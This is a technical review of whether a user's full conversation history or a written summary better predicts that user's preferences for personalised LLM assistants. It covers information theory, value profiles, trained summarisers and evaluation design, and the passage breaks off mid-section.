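# When a User's Full History Predicts Preferences Better Than a Written Summary

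## Raw history, summaries and four kinds of preference

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text in reply. Without information about the user, it draws its answers to a given question from the same distribution, whoever asks. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines personalisation as tailoring a system's output to the preferences, needs and characteristics of a person or a group. The survey covers methods that train information about the user into the model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and methods that leave the parameters unchanged and put the information into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the request.

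Personalising a model through its prompt is a form of conditioning. If $x$ is the request, $y$ the response and $c$ some text about the user, the model draws $y$ from $P(y \mid x, c)$ instead of $P(y \mid x)$. The model itself does not change, so removing $c$ removes the personalisation. The model can use only the information about the user that appears in $c$ or in the request.

The source for $c$ is a record of what the user did. *FleetPilot* (2026), a paper on personalised responses, represents the record of user $u$ as a set of pairs, $D_u = \{(X_i, Y_i)\}$, where $X_i$ is a past query and $Y_i$ the recorded response. It describes such a record as observations of the user's preferences, not a complete specification of them. If a user has asked for a shorter answer twelve times, a model must still infer that they will want less text next time. The model that answers makes this inference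 with the new request available if $c$ is the record itself, but if $c$ is a summary, another model or the same one has already made it.

### One user and four forms of record

An invented user, a data analyst, has sent an assistant 60 requests. The analyst wanted short answers to 52 of them and long worked answers to the other 8, which were all about statistics. The analyst twice rejected the same charting library without giving a reason, and switched from British to American spelling at request 40. Once, in request 17, the analyst told the assistant never to put client names in files.

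The simplest choice for $c$ is the raw history, which is all 60 requests and their replies in the original words. (For users of other services, it might be a list of ratings or purchases.) Raw history loses no information, but it is long. The histories in Hayashi and Shin's *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) averaged about 157,000 characters, or some 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A system that relies on raw history sends all of that with every request.

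Retrieved excerpts are original passages that the system selects from the history because they resemble the current request. Hayashi and Shin split every message into sentences and convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They rank the sentences by how close their embeddings are to the request's, select from the top until they nearly reach a fixed character limit, and put the selected sentences back in their original order. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) instead uses BM25 for the ranking, an older score that counts shared words and gives more weight to uncommon ones. Both methods give the model the user's own sentences unaltered, but they can miss relevant sentences that don't resemble the request. In an example from Hayashi and Shin, a request for a morning routine may depend on a remark about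 night shifts, although the two share hardly any words.

Extracted notes are short, separate statements, such as "Never put client names in files", that a model draws from the history and stores one by one. Mem0, an open-source memory system, works this way. It extracts candidate facts after each interaction, then decides whether to add, update, delete or keep them (*From Long Context to Selective Memory*, 2026). In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give each note four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations where it applies) and its status (active, superseded or retracted).

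A summary is a short text, written by a person or a model, that describes the user's preferences in general terms. The distinction between a summary and extracted notes isn't sharp, since a long enough list of notes reads much like a summary. But a system can edit or fetch one note and leave the rest alone, whereas a summary is a single piece of prose in which each statement leaves less room for the others.

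Commercial assistants mix these forms, and they have not converged. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves memory as separate topics while the user chats, and it can also search past chats for relevant passages. The older version, which some enterprise customers still have, keeps one synthesis of the user's chats and updates it every 24 hours. ChatGPT went roughly the other way. It began in 2024 with a list of saved memories, and OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process that synthesises memory from many conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, warns that the summary a user can inspect is a high-level view and may omit details. (ChatGPT can draw on past chats as well, so an omission there need not mean that the detail is out of reach.)

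### How a summary comes about

The summariser is the model that writes the summary. The reader is the model that later receives it and has to predict a choice or write a response. The same model can fill both roles.

The system gives the summariser the entire history if it fits and otherwise part of it, such as the beginning and the latest exchanges. The instructions for summarising it differ a good deal. Hayashi and Shin ask for a set number of characters under three headings (preferences, background, concerns) and tell the summariser to keep concrete details such as names, numbers and dates. *CARD* (2026) asks for a compact profile of the user's writing style, "recurring topics or preferences" and consistent formatting patterns. *MIRROR* (2026) asks for a complete report on the user's preferences for content, organisation, tone and level of detail, and forbids quoting whole sentences from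 the history. A remark that the user made only once hardly qualifies under CARD's wording but may get into MIRROR's report, though probably not in the user's own words.

The summariser then generalises. In an example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the three episodes become one rule, that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. The rule is easier to use than the episodes, but it no longer shows how often the user made the correction, how recently, or in what sort of document.

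The summary needs updating as the user keeps talking. Some systems rewrite it from the whole history. *Akashic* (2026) describes a common alternative, a running summary that the summariser updates after each turn or once enough new text has piled up. Later prompts contain only that summary and perhaps a short stretch of recent conversation. If the summariser works from only the old summary and the new text, a detail it leaves out of one update is lost until the user repeats it.

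Finally, the user types a new request and the system pastes the summary into the prompt. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, put the summary of past conversations in a marked block and instructed the model to tailor its responses to the summary and not to mention having it.

The order of these steps matters more than any one of them, because the summariser usually finishes before the request exists. *WhenLoss* (Yu, Lin and Wu, 2026) separates a write stage, before the question, from a retrieval stage, at question time. In its opening example, a user chats with an assistant for three months and then asks which Thai place they mentioned liking in April. In April, the summariser had no particular reason to keep the restaurant over one of the project deadlines around it. *MemRefine* (2026) formalises the problem as choosing the compressed store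 that does best against the least favourable future query, without seeing any future queries.

Most summarisers don't see the current request, and "summary" here means one written without it unless stated otherwise. HabitusMem is one exception. Its writer model reads the raw history together with the request and passes on only the relevant claims. But whenever the request changes, the system has to use compute to reread the raw log, so the log must be kept.

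### The four kinds

Suppose a summariser reads the analyst's 60 requests and returns "Prefers brief, direct answers; works in data analysis". Both clauses are true, but a summary like this tends to omit four kinds of preference.

A conditional preference holds only in certain situations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ties each such preference to a context factor, which is a person, place, tool or activity that triggers the preference. Its example is a researcher who wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen and to embrace computational ones when working with Dr. Park. The researcher has not changed their mind between the two papers. The analyst's preference for long answers on statistics is also conditional. The scope can be much narrower than a subject. In HabitusMem, for example, one user's instruction about oat milk covers a single delivery.

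An evolving preference replaces, weakens or cancels an earlier one. It can look like a conditional preference in the record, since both leave contradictory statements. Kim and colleagues tell them apart by the context factor. Opposite wishes can both hold under different factors, but under the same factor the later one replaces the earlier. Lu and colleagues also distinguish a superseded preference from a retracted one, where the user asks the assistant to stop using information that may still be true. The analyst's switch from British to American spelling is a simple replacement, and counting requests gives the wrong answer because 39 are in British spelling and only 21 in American.

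An idiosyncratic preference is a taste for or against a particular item or detail that the user's general profile would not predict. Lu and colleagues describe a shopper who likes mid-priced, layered red wines but has repeatedly rejected the Penfolds brand. Someone who knew only the shopper's general taste might well order a Penfolds. Hayashi and Shin print a real summary that omits a preference of this kind. The summariser organised the text around the user's interest in art and left out a remark about preferring modern skincare formulations to heritage remedies. The analyst's preference about the charting library is also idiosyncratic, because nobody could guess it from a liking for brief answers.

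A rare constraint is a requirement that seldom matters, that the user may have stated only once, and that has serious consequences when broken. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds scenarios around such rules. In one, the user mentions during an incident review that every public-facing endpoint (an address where outside software can reach a service) is supposed to have rate limiting, a cap on how many requests it accepts. Sessions later, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint. Another scenario involves a ban on `eval()`, a function that runs text as code, followed by a task for which it is the obvious tool. In both, the user doesn't mention the rule in the later request, so the assistant has to bring it up unprompted. The analyst's instruction about client names is also a rare constraint.

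These definitions depend on different criteria (where a preference applies, whether it still holds, how easy it is to guess, how much harm a breach does), so one preference can fall under several. The client-name rule is a rare constraint and also a conditional preference, because it applies only to requests that produce a file. If the analyst later allowed names in internal drafts, it would be an evolving preference as well. The charting library is harder to classify, because two rejections without a reason could reflect a standing dislike or complaints about two particular charts, and the record doesn't show which.

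| In the analyst's history | Kind | In the two-clause summary |
|---|---|---|
| 52 requests for short answers | General taste | Kept |
| 8 requests for long worked answers, all on statistics | Conditional | Dropped, and the first clause points the other way |
| One charting library, rejected twice | Idiosyncratic | Dropped |
| British spelling, then American from request 40 | Evolving | Dropped |
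| No client names in files, stated in request 17 | Rare constraint | Dropped |

Some losses are worse than others. Where the summary omits a preference, the reader falls back on its defaults, which may be fine, since many models use American spelling anyway. On statistics, the reader would be better off with no summary, because "prefers brief, direct answers" is the wrong instruction there. A summariser might also have saved the analyst's wishes about the library, which is a rejected option, and the client names, which is a negation. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists rejected options and negations among the low-salience details that later queries often depend on.

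Part of the difficulty is choosing what to include, since a summary could state all of these preferences in eighteen words: "Brief answers, but full working for statistics; American spelling; not that charting library; no client names in files." That is easy to write for someone who already knows which details count, but the summariser has to predict which ones will matter from 60 conversations that also contain column names, deadlines, file formats and half-finished ideas.

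### The decision

Whoever builds or judges such an assistant has to choose whether the reader receives the history, the summary, or some of each for this user and this task. The right choice depends on the request, as three possible versions of request 61 show. If the analyst wants a column renamed, the two-clause summary is enough, and sending it takes very few tokens. If the analyst wants to know why two significance tests disagree, the reader needs at least one of the 8 statistics requests. If the analyst wants last quarter's figures exported with a separate file for each client, the obvious solution puts the client's name on each file, and whether that is right depends on one sentence from request 17.

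Sending the whole history every time would cover all three, in that the relevant words would be somewhere in the prompt. It costs the most and is not necessarily the most accurate option, because a summary can predict better than the history it came from. Liu and colleagues' own system combines the two approaches. For each request, it retrieves ten blocks of past conversation, shows three verbatim and replaces the other seven with notes. *Less Is Personal* (2026) argues that the useful amount of history depends on the current request and on which records the system has already selected. On that view, no single setting is right for the analyst, and a designer who wants one must first estimate how often each sort of request will come up and how serious a mistake on it would be.

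## Why a summary loses information and can still predict better

A summary made from a history cannot contain more information about the user than the history does. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Write $H$ for the raw history, $S = t(H)$ for the summary that a summariser $t$ makes from it, and $Y$ for the user's next choice. Then

$$I(S; Y) \le I(H; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the history can run the summariser on it, so any prediction they could make from the summary they could also make from the history. It doesn't matter that the summariser knows a lot about people in general, or that it picks some of its words at random, since neither gives it further facts about this user.

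The two sides are equal if the summary keeps everything in the history that is relevant to the choice. For the invented analyst, "prefers brief, direct answers" may predict almost as well as the history when the request is to rename a column, but it predicts much worse when the request is about significance tests. By this reasoning, the history always predicts at least as well as the summary, and the only argument for a summary is that it takes less compute to process.

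The inequality describes an observer who makes the best possible use of everything it receives, which no real reader does. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages that are encrypted. They have high mutual information with an opponent's plans because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an observer with an ordinary computer learns nothing from them. Decrypting the messages adds no information in the formal sense, yet it lets the ordinary observer predict what the opponent will do.

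A model has to work through several steps to use a raw history. To give the analyst a long answer on statistics, it must pick out 8 requests from 60, notice that they share a subject, see that the analyst wanted a different kind of answer to them, and recognise that the new request is of the same sort. If a summary contains the words "full working for statistics", the model only has to do the last step.

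### Information that a reader can use

Xu and colleagues define a measure of information that depends on who is looking. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that the observer is able to use, $c$ the text about the user and $X$ the request. The quantity

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid c, X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[c, X](Y)\right]$$

is the lowest average loss that any predictor $f$ in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach, where the loss on one choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that $f$ gave to what the user actually chose. Usable information, or predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the fall in this loss when the reader gets the text:

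$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(c \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing, X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid c, X).$$

Suppose a reader with no text about the user gives a probability of 0.5 to the reply the user picks. Its loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. If a summary raises that probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51, a reduction of 0.18 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The summary's usable information is the average reduction over many choices.

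If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds again. With any narrower set, processing can increase the amount of usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, explains that this is not a contradiction because transforming an input creates no new information and can only make existing information easier to use.

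To estimate how much a text helps a model predict a user's choices, a researcher trains one model with the text and one without, then takes the difference between their losses on choices that neither model was trained on. The result depends on the model. The same summary can help a small model more than the full history does, but help a large model less.

In theory, usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require $\mathcal{V}$ to include predictors that ignore the text. A model that receives a summary in its prompt has no such guarantee. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value for a single case can be negative, which means the model would have done better without the input. For example, the analyst's two-clause summary makes the model's prediction worse on a statistics request. Estimates also assume that the training and test data are alike, so a measured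 advantage can disappear when a user moves on to new subjects.

### How much of a record survives in a value profile

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) exta the measure to include the question being answered, as in the formula above, and uses it to compare a person's record with a summary of it. The comparison uses six datasets in which many people, the raters, choose among fixed options. Four are large: OpinionQA (opinions in a US survey), a set of hate speech judgements, DICES (judgements of whether a conversation is toxic) and ValuePrism (moral judgements). The other two, on political opinions in the UK and on preferences between chatbot replies, have fewer than 10,000 ratings each, and their results are noisy.

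Sorensen and colleagues randomly split each rater's answers into a history and a test part. A summariser read the history and wrote a value profile, a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the rater might hold. They did not train the summariser, but prompted it to list general beliefs that would carry over to other situations and to avoid anything too specific to one question. The reader, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, then predicted the rater's test answers. They trained one copy of the reader on each kind of information (nothing, demographics, raw examples, or a profile) using half of the raters, and measured its loss on the other half. They repeated this with five different splits.

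The table gives the usable information in nats, with profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the three summarisers. "Kept" is the information the reader could use from the profile, as a share of what it could use from the largest set of raw examples.

| Dataset | Raw examples | Profile | Kept | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.158 | 0.117 | 74% | 0.128 |
| Hate speech | 0.079 | 0.060 | 76% | 0.003 |
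| DICES | 0.105 | 0.074 | 71% | 0.002 |
| ValuePrism | 0.305 | 0.286 | 94% | not available |

Raw examples were the most useful on all four datasets. Profiles came second and demographics third, except on OpinionQA, where demographics were more useful than profiles because they include political party and ideology, which predict answers to a political survey very well. The reader did better still there with demographics and profile together, reaching 0.158 nats, the same as with 32 raw examples.

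So a general profile of a person keeps more than 70% of the information this reader could use in the examples. The loss looks smaller when measured by accuracy. On DICES, the reader got 71.8% of answers right with no information, 75.7% with a profile and 77.0% with examples. A profile is as useful to the reader as 8 raw examples on OpinionQA, between 4 and 8 on hate speech and DICES, and slightly more than 16 on ValuePrism.

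The study treated each value, right or duty in ValuePrism as a rater, instead of using people, so behind each record there is a short phrase for the summariser to recover. When the reader received the true phrase, it reached 0.358 nats, more than it got from 32 examples. (This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the phrase did not come from the examples.) ValuePrism is the most favourable case possible for a summary, so we probably can't infer much about human users from the 94%.

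The other percentages may also be somewhat too high. The paper's main text describes the profile and the largest set of raw examples as coming from the same ratings. But according to its reproducibility notes, the summariser read every rating in a rater's history part, while the reader saw at most 32 of them, or 16 on DICES. DICES has about 400 ratings per rater, so its histories would average around 200. If the notes are right, a DICES profile based on about 200 ratings gave the reader less than 16 raw ratings did.

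The choice of summariser made a large difference, even with the same reader and raters. With the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as summariser, the profiles kept 43% on OpinionQA and 18% on hate speech. On DICES, both Gemma summarisers scored below zero, at −14% and −36%, so the reader predicted worse with their profiles than with nothing.

Sorensen and colleagues then asked whether each rater needs their own profile. They searched 100 candidate profiles for the small set that predicts best when each rater is assigned one profile from the set. A new rater gets the profile that best predicts their known ratings. With only two shared profiles, the reader kept 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA (the paper's appendix has 56%). The two DICES profiles describe someone with a high tolerance for offensive language and someone who reacts strongly to overt negativity.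 The two OpinionQA profiles largely separate liberals from conservatives. If people differ mainly along one such line, a summary that puts them on the correct side of it captures most of the information useful for predicting their ratings.

This sort of grouping works poorly on the other two datasets, hate speech and ValuePrism. Two shared profiles kept nothing on either dataset, and eight kept only 46% on hate speech and 23% on ValuePrism. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed better groups, but the pattern is plausible because ValuePrism contains thousands of distinct values and the hate speech profiles list particular things that a rater does or doesn't find offensive.

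On DICES, eight shared profiles kept 93%, compared with 71% for profiles written for each individual. The shared profiles probably did better because the assignment step checks each candidate against the rater's actual ratings, while nobody checks the individual profiles. A shared profile that fits the rater can therefore predict better than an individual profile that is slightly wrong.

Results differ between the two small datasets. For preferences between chatbot replies, profiles gave the reader about twice as much information as raw examples (0.020 nats against 0.009), though with so few ratings the reversal could be noise. On the UK dataset, Sorensen and colleagues also had the reader predict the justifications people wrote in their own words. Past examples helped with these and profiles didn't, perhaps because some people begin every justification with the same phrase, which a list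 of values doesn't record.

### A trained summary that beats the examples

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, found the opposite order. Their method, Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), has a reward model as its reader. A reward model scores a response by how much the user would like it, and developers use such scores to train assistants. Given a summary $z$, the model's probability that the user prefers response $A$ to response $B$ is

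$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A \mid z) - r(B \mid z)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

PLUS alternates between training a summariser and training a reward model. The summariser reads a few of a user's past choices and writes a summary of under 50 words. The reward model then uses the summary to predict a different choice by the same user. The summariser is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the user's actual choice. The reward model then trains on the new summaries. Because the summariser is rewarded only for how well this reward model predicts from its summaries, the training comes close to maximising usable information directly.

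The main tests used simulated users. In UltraFeedback-P2, every user prefers either the more helpful or the more honest of two responses. In UltraFeedback-P4, each user cares about some subset of four qualities. Nam and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed. In Pets, half of the users prefer to hear about dogs and half about cats. A variant trains on these users but tests on users who like birds or rabbits. The figures are the percentage of choices that a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model predicted correctly.

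| What the reward model received | UltraFeedback-P2 | UltraFeedback-P4 | Pets | Pets, new animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 58.1 | 53.5 | 44.2 | 49.5 |
| Raw past examples | 59.6 | 57.2 | 100 | 72.5 |
| Summary, untrained summariser | 59.9 | 56.9 | 96.2 | 85.8 |
| Summary, trained by PLUS | 69.4 | 62.1 | 99.8 | 93.7 |
| The user's true preference | 69.1 | 70.6 | 100 | 100 |

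In UltraFeedback-P2, users' past examples contained information that the reward model could barely use in raw form. The model did no better with the true preference than with PLUS summaries, so a better description of the user would not have helped. The summariser had only two to four past examples, so those examples must have contained enough to tell the two types of user apart. Yet giving the reward model the same examples in raw form raised its accuracy by just 1.5 points.

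PLUS's gain on UltraFeedback-P2 came from training the summariser and the reward model together. Its 3-billion-parameter summariser adds a second, larger model, but a reward model with 7 billion parameters reached only 61.8% from the raw examples. A stronger summariser didn't help by itself, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained to read GPT-4o's summaries reached 59.3%. *POPI* (2025), which also trains its summaries, suggests that brevity isn't the explanation either. Its trained summaries run to about 50 tokens and the untrained ones to about 500, but instructing the untrained summariser to write short summaries left its performance essentially unchanged.

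On the Pets test with new animals, training matters less. Accuracy with raw examples fell from 100% to 72.5%, presumably because the reward model had learned to match cats with cats rather than to match whichever animal appears in the history with the animal in the response. Accuracy with untrained summaries was 85.8%. The 95% intervals are about ten points either way, so the gap between PLUS and raw examples is probably real, but the gap between PLUS and untrained summaries may be due to chance.

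Some of the untrained summaries were wrong. One user cared only about which animal the text was about, but the summariser wrote that they prefer short, factual information and tend to reject detailed anecdotes. That is a reasonable guess from three examples, but it is useless for predicting this user's preferences.

The ten-point gain may be hard to reproduce. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reran PLUS with small reward models on three benchmarks, including both UltraFeedback sets, and got accuracies between about 51% and 59%, well below 69.4%. Nam and colleagues themselves warn that the joint training may be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

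The gain was also much smaller with real people. PRISM is a dataset of conversations in which people from 75 countries rated replies from different chatbots. On new conversations from users in its training data, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices, against 60.1% with raw examples and 59.8% with no user information. The test set has about 1,000 choices, which gives each figure a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so these differences could be due to chance. For users outside the training data, PLUS predicted only 59.7%, against 60.6% with raw examples and 62.9% with no user information.

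Nam and colleagues also gave the PRISM summaries to GPT-4o and report that its personalised responses beat the default ones 72% of the time. However, the judge was another reward model, conditioned on what users had said they care about, and a model of that type predicted new users' real choices only 62.3% of the time. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question with people in *PRISM-X*, bringing back 530 of the PRISM participants for blind conversations with four models. One model's prompt included the participant's demographics and, in half of the conditions, a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the participant's data. Participants preferred that model's first reply in 17.7% of trials and the unpersonalised model's in 22.0%. The personalised replies were shorter, and their disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant once Kirk and colleagues adjusted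 for length. The experiment tested neither PLUS summaries nor raw histories, so it can't show which is better, but it gives a reason to discount a win rate from a simulated judge.

The simulated users matter most for the choice between history and summary. A user in UltraFeedback-P2 wants, for example, honesty on every subject, so a short sentence describes the user completely and there are no exceptions for a summary to drop. The summariser is also instructed not to focus on the topics of specific conversations. If it followed that instruction for the analyst, who wants long answers on one topic only, it would leave out the exception.

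### When the reader has learned to use the history

In the PLUS experiments, the reward model was trained on the same kind of input it would later receive. Most assistants run on a general model that hasn't been trained to read this kind of history. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) show how much that can change the comparison between summaries and full histories. They trained a summariser called AlignXplore+ and tested Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks, giving it either the summaries or the raw histories.

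With the untrained reader, summaries gave higher accuracy than raw history on seven of the nine benchmarks. On AlignX, where the reader has to infer preferences from conversations, accuracy was 75.0% with summaries and 59.6% with raw history. Raw history did better on MovieLens, a record of films that people watched and rated, with 88.6% compared to 75.8% for summaries. It also did better on the dialogue benchmark PersonaMem, with 61.4% compared to 58.1%. The MovieLens result makes sense if a list of titles is easy for the reader to use and hard to replace with a description.

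Liu, Guan and colleagues then tested TALLRec, a version of the same reader with extra training on raw histories. It beat the summaries on PersonaMem and on all three recommendation benchmarks, reaching 97.9% on MovieLens. Summaries still did better on AlignX and the other conversational tasks. But TALLRec scored just under 50%, which is chance, when the history came from conversations and the prediction concerned news articles, or the other way round. Summaries made from conversations scored 74.9% on news, though summaries made from news clicks scored 51.1% on conversations, barely above chance. A team with one fixed task and plenty of training data can therefore train its reader to use the history, but a summary is safer if the same record has to serve several tasks.

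A summary can also score as well as the full history because the reader makes little use of either. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, repeated a study that predicts film ratings from either a user's past reviews or a profile of the user. The average error was 0.76 stars with reviews and 0.78 with profiles, and the two ranked films equally well. But they found that the profile mostly moved the user's predicted ratings up or down together. Changing a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers raised the predictions for romance, action and crime films by about the same amount. In a test with one film that the user had chosen and 99 that they hadn't, the reader with a profile did worse than a plain popularity ranking. Only a comparison with a reader that has no information, like the one in Sorensen and colleagues' study, can show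 whether a tie means that the summary is excellent or that the reader isn't really using either source.

### A break-even rule for exceptions

It takes only a little algebra to see how exceptions tip the balance. Suppose a user has a default preference and one exception to it. A share $q$ of requests falls under the exception, and the remaining $1-q$ under the default. The summary contains only the default, and the reader follows it every time. It is then right on every ordinary request and wrong on every exceptional one, so its accuracy is

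$$A_{\text{summary}} = 1 - q.$$

With the raw history, the reader can get exceptional requests right, but it can also carry the exception over to requests where it doesn't belong. Let $h$ be the hit rate, the share of exceptional requests on which the reader follows the exception. Let $m$ be the misapplication rate, the share of ordinary requests on which it wrongly does so. Then

$$A_{\text{history}} = (1-q)(1-m) + qh.$$

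Subtracting one from the other leaves $qh - (1-q)m$, so the history wins when

$$qh > (1-q)m.$$

The left side is the share of all requests where using the history corrects a wrong prediction, and the right side is the share where it makes a correct prediction wrong. Since most requests are ordinary, a small misapplication rate can cancel the gain from a good hit rate.

For the analyst, 8 of 60 requests were about statistics, so $q = 8/60$. The two-clause summary gets all 8 wrong and the other 52 right, which is a score of 86.7%. Suppose the reader with the raw history gives a long answer on 60% of statistics requests ($h = 0.6$). It then gains 4.8 requests in every 60, but loses 0.52 of a request for each percentage point of misapplication. The history therefore predicts better than the summary if $m$ is below $4.8/52$, or about 9%. At $m = 5\%$ it scores 90.3%, while at $m = 15\%$ it scores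 81.7% and the analyst would be better off with the summary.

The threshold falls quickly as exceptions get rarer. With the same hit rate and one exceptional request in 60, the history predicts better only if $m$ is below about 1%. With one in four, the threshold is 20%. If there are no exceptions, as with the UltraFeedback users, $q = 0$ and the difference is $-m$, so under this rule the history can at best tie with a correct summary.

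The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The summary states the default correctly, and the reader always obeys it. Sorensen and colleagues' results on DICES, where two summarisers did worse than nothing, show that this can fail. If it does, the summary scores less than $1-q$ and the history has an easier task.
- The only way the history harms an ordinary request is through the exception. In practice irrelevant history can lower accuracy by itself, and any such loss has to go into $m$.
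- Future requests follow the same mix as past ones. If the analyst starts a statistics course next month, $q$ jumps and the old calculation is out of date.
- All errors cost the same. A long answer where a short one would do is a nuisance, whereas a client's name in a file may be a breach of contract, and errors like that need a heavier weight.

Like usable information, both $h$ and $m$ depend on the reader and the length of the history. Neither Sorensen and colleagues nor Nam and colleagues report results separately for exceptions and ordinary cases, so a designer has to measure the two rates rather than take them from the published figures. Measuring them requires two sets of test requests, one where the exception applies and one where it looks as though it might but doesn't.

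The rule extends easily to a summary that does mention the exception. Such a summary has its own hit rate $h_S$ and misapplication rate $m_S$, and the history wins when

$$q(h - h_S) > (1-q)(m - m_S).$$

Suppose the analyst's summary includes "full working for statistics", and the reader follows it on 90% of statistics requests and misapplies it on 2% of the others. Over 60 requests, this summary gains 7.2 and loses about 1, a net gain of 6.2 over the two-clause version. The raw history at $h = 0.6$ and $m = 5\%$ gains 4.8 and loses 2.6, a net gain of 2.2. With those numbers, adding the four words to the summary helps more than providing the whole record, provided that the summariser knew to write them.

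## Comparing history and summary at equal length

A designer has to measure whether a real summariser would write those four words. They could give a reader the raw history, then a summary instead, and count the correct predictions each time, but the result would be hard to interpret. The history may be twenty times longer than the summary, so a difference could come from the amount of text and not its form. A tie at 50% could mean that both texts were equally useful, or that half the questions were easy to guess.

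A fair comparison uses the same reader, questions, text length and instructions for both the history and the summary. *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) added rules to the prompt on how to use remembered information, and accuracy with the full history rose from 49.3% to 55.6%. A summary tested with those rules would look better than a history tested without them, even if the two were equally useful.

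A history cut to the length of a summary is no longer the full history, so an equal-length comparison tests the summary against part of the record, such as its beginning, its end or a set of retrieved excerpts. The experiment also includes the full history as one of three reference conditions.

### The three references

Suppose the analyst asks for a separate file for each client, and only one of the four candidate replies keeps the clients' names out of the files.

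In the no-information condition, the model sees only the request and the replies. If it still picks the right reply, we can't learn anything about histories or summaries from that question. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B 5,000 four-way questions, and it got 40.0% right without any information about the user, so the 25% chance level is no substitute for running this condition. With the full history it got 49.3%, a gain of about nine points. With notes from Mem0 it got 45.0%, which is 20 points above chance but only 5 points above the no-information condition.

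The full-history condition tests whether shortening the record made predictions less accurate. It is also the practical alternative, since a system that keeps the history can send all of it if it fits in the context window.

In the evidence-only condition, the reader sees only the passage that reveals the relevant preference, which for the analyst is the sentence from request 17. If the reader still picks the wrong reply, it is failing to apply the rule, and no summary or history will fix that. If it is right with the evidence alone but wrong with the full history, it has trouble finding or using the rule among everything else. If it is right with the full history but wrong with the summary, the summary probably omitted the rule or stated it too vaguely.

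People sometimes confuse evidence-only scores with scores from a full record, but the two are not comparable. LongMemEval is a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) found that the highest score in the audit, 481 from a public repository, came from a version of the data that contains only the evidence sessions. That version has about 2 sessions per question, while the standard version has 40 to 60.

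With the no-information and full-history scores, we can put any shortened text on a common scale. If $A_c$ is the reader's accuracy with text $c$, the share of the history's benefit that the text recovers is

$$G_c = \frac{A_c - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

A text with $G_c = 0$ predicts preferences only as well as no text at all, and one with $G_c = 1$ predicts them as well as the full history. Values above 1 are possible because a text can predict preferences better than the full history does.

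### The questions in PersonaMem-v2

Hayashi and Shin ran this kind of comparison on PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark of simulated users. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025, *PERSONAMEM-V2*) built it by using GPT-5 to expand 1,000 short character sketches into detailed personas and write preferences for each one. GPT-5 then turned each preference into a conversation of two to six turns, where the preference usually comes up while the user is asking for something else. For example, a user might ask for help polishing an email that mentions where they like to eat. Joined together, these conversations form a history of up to 32,000 tokens. A longer version adds coding and maths dialogues unrelated to the user and runs to 128,000 tokens.

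Each question consists of a new request and four reasonable replies, only one of which fits the user. Jiang and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer without the history, and questions where a wrong reply also fitted the user's preference. Only about 30% of the generated questions passed all the filters.

The benchmark labels some preferences as stereotypical and others as anti-stereotypical, which this report calls typical and atypical. To check the labels, Jiang and colleagues showed a model only the preference and asked it to guess what sort of person holds it. The guess is close to the real persona when the preference is typical and conflicts with it when the preference is atypical. Atypical preferences are therefore close to what this report calls idiosyncratic ones, but they are judged against the user's background, not the user's other choices.

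There are also neutral preferences, preferences related to therapy or health, and preferences the user later asks the assistant to forget. In the last case, the right reply doesn't rely on the preference.

### A tie in the totals

Hayashi and Shin sampled 30 questions from each of these six types, 180 in all, with no more than one question per persona. They left out a seventh type, on sensitive information, because its evidence comes directly before the request. The two readers, GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5, had to choose one reply even if the text didn't make clear which was correct.

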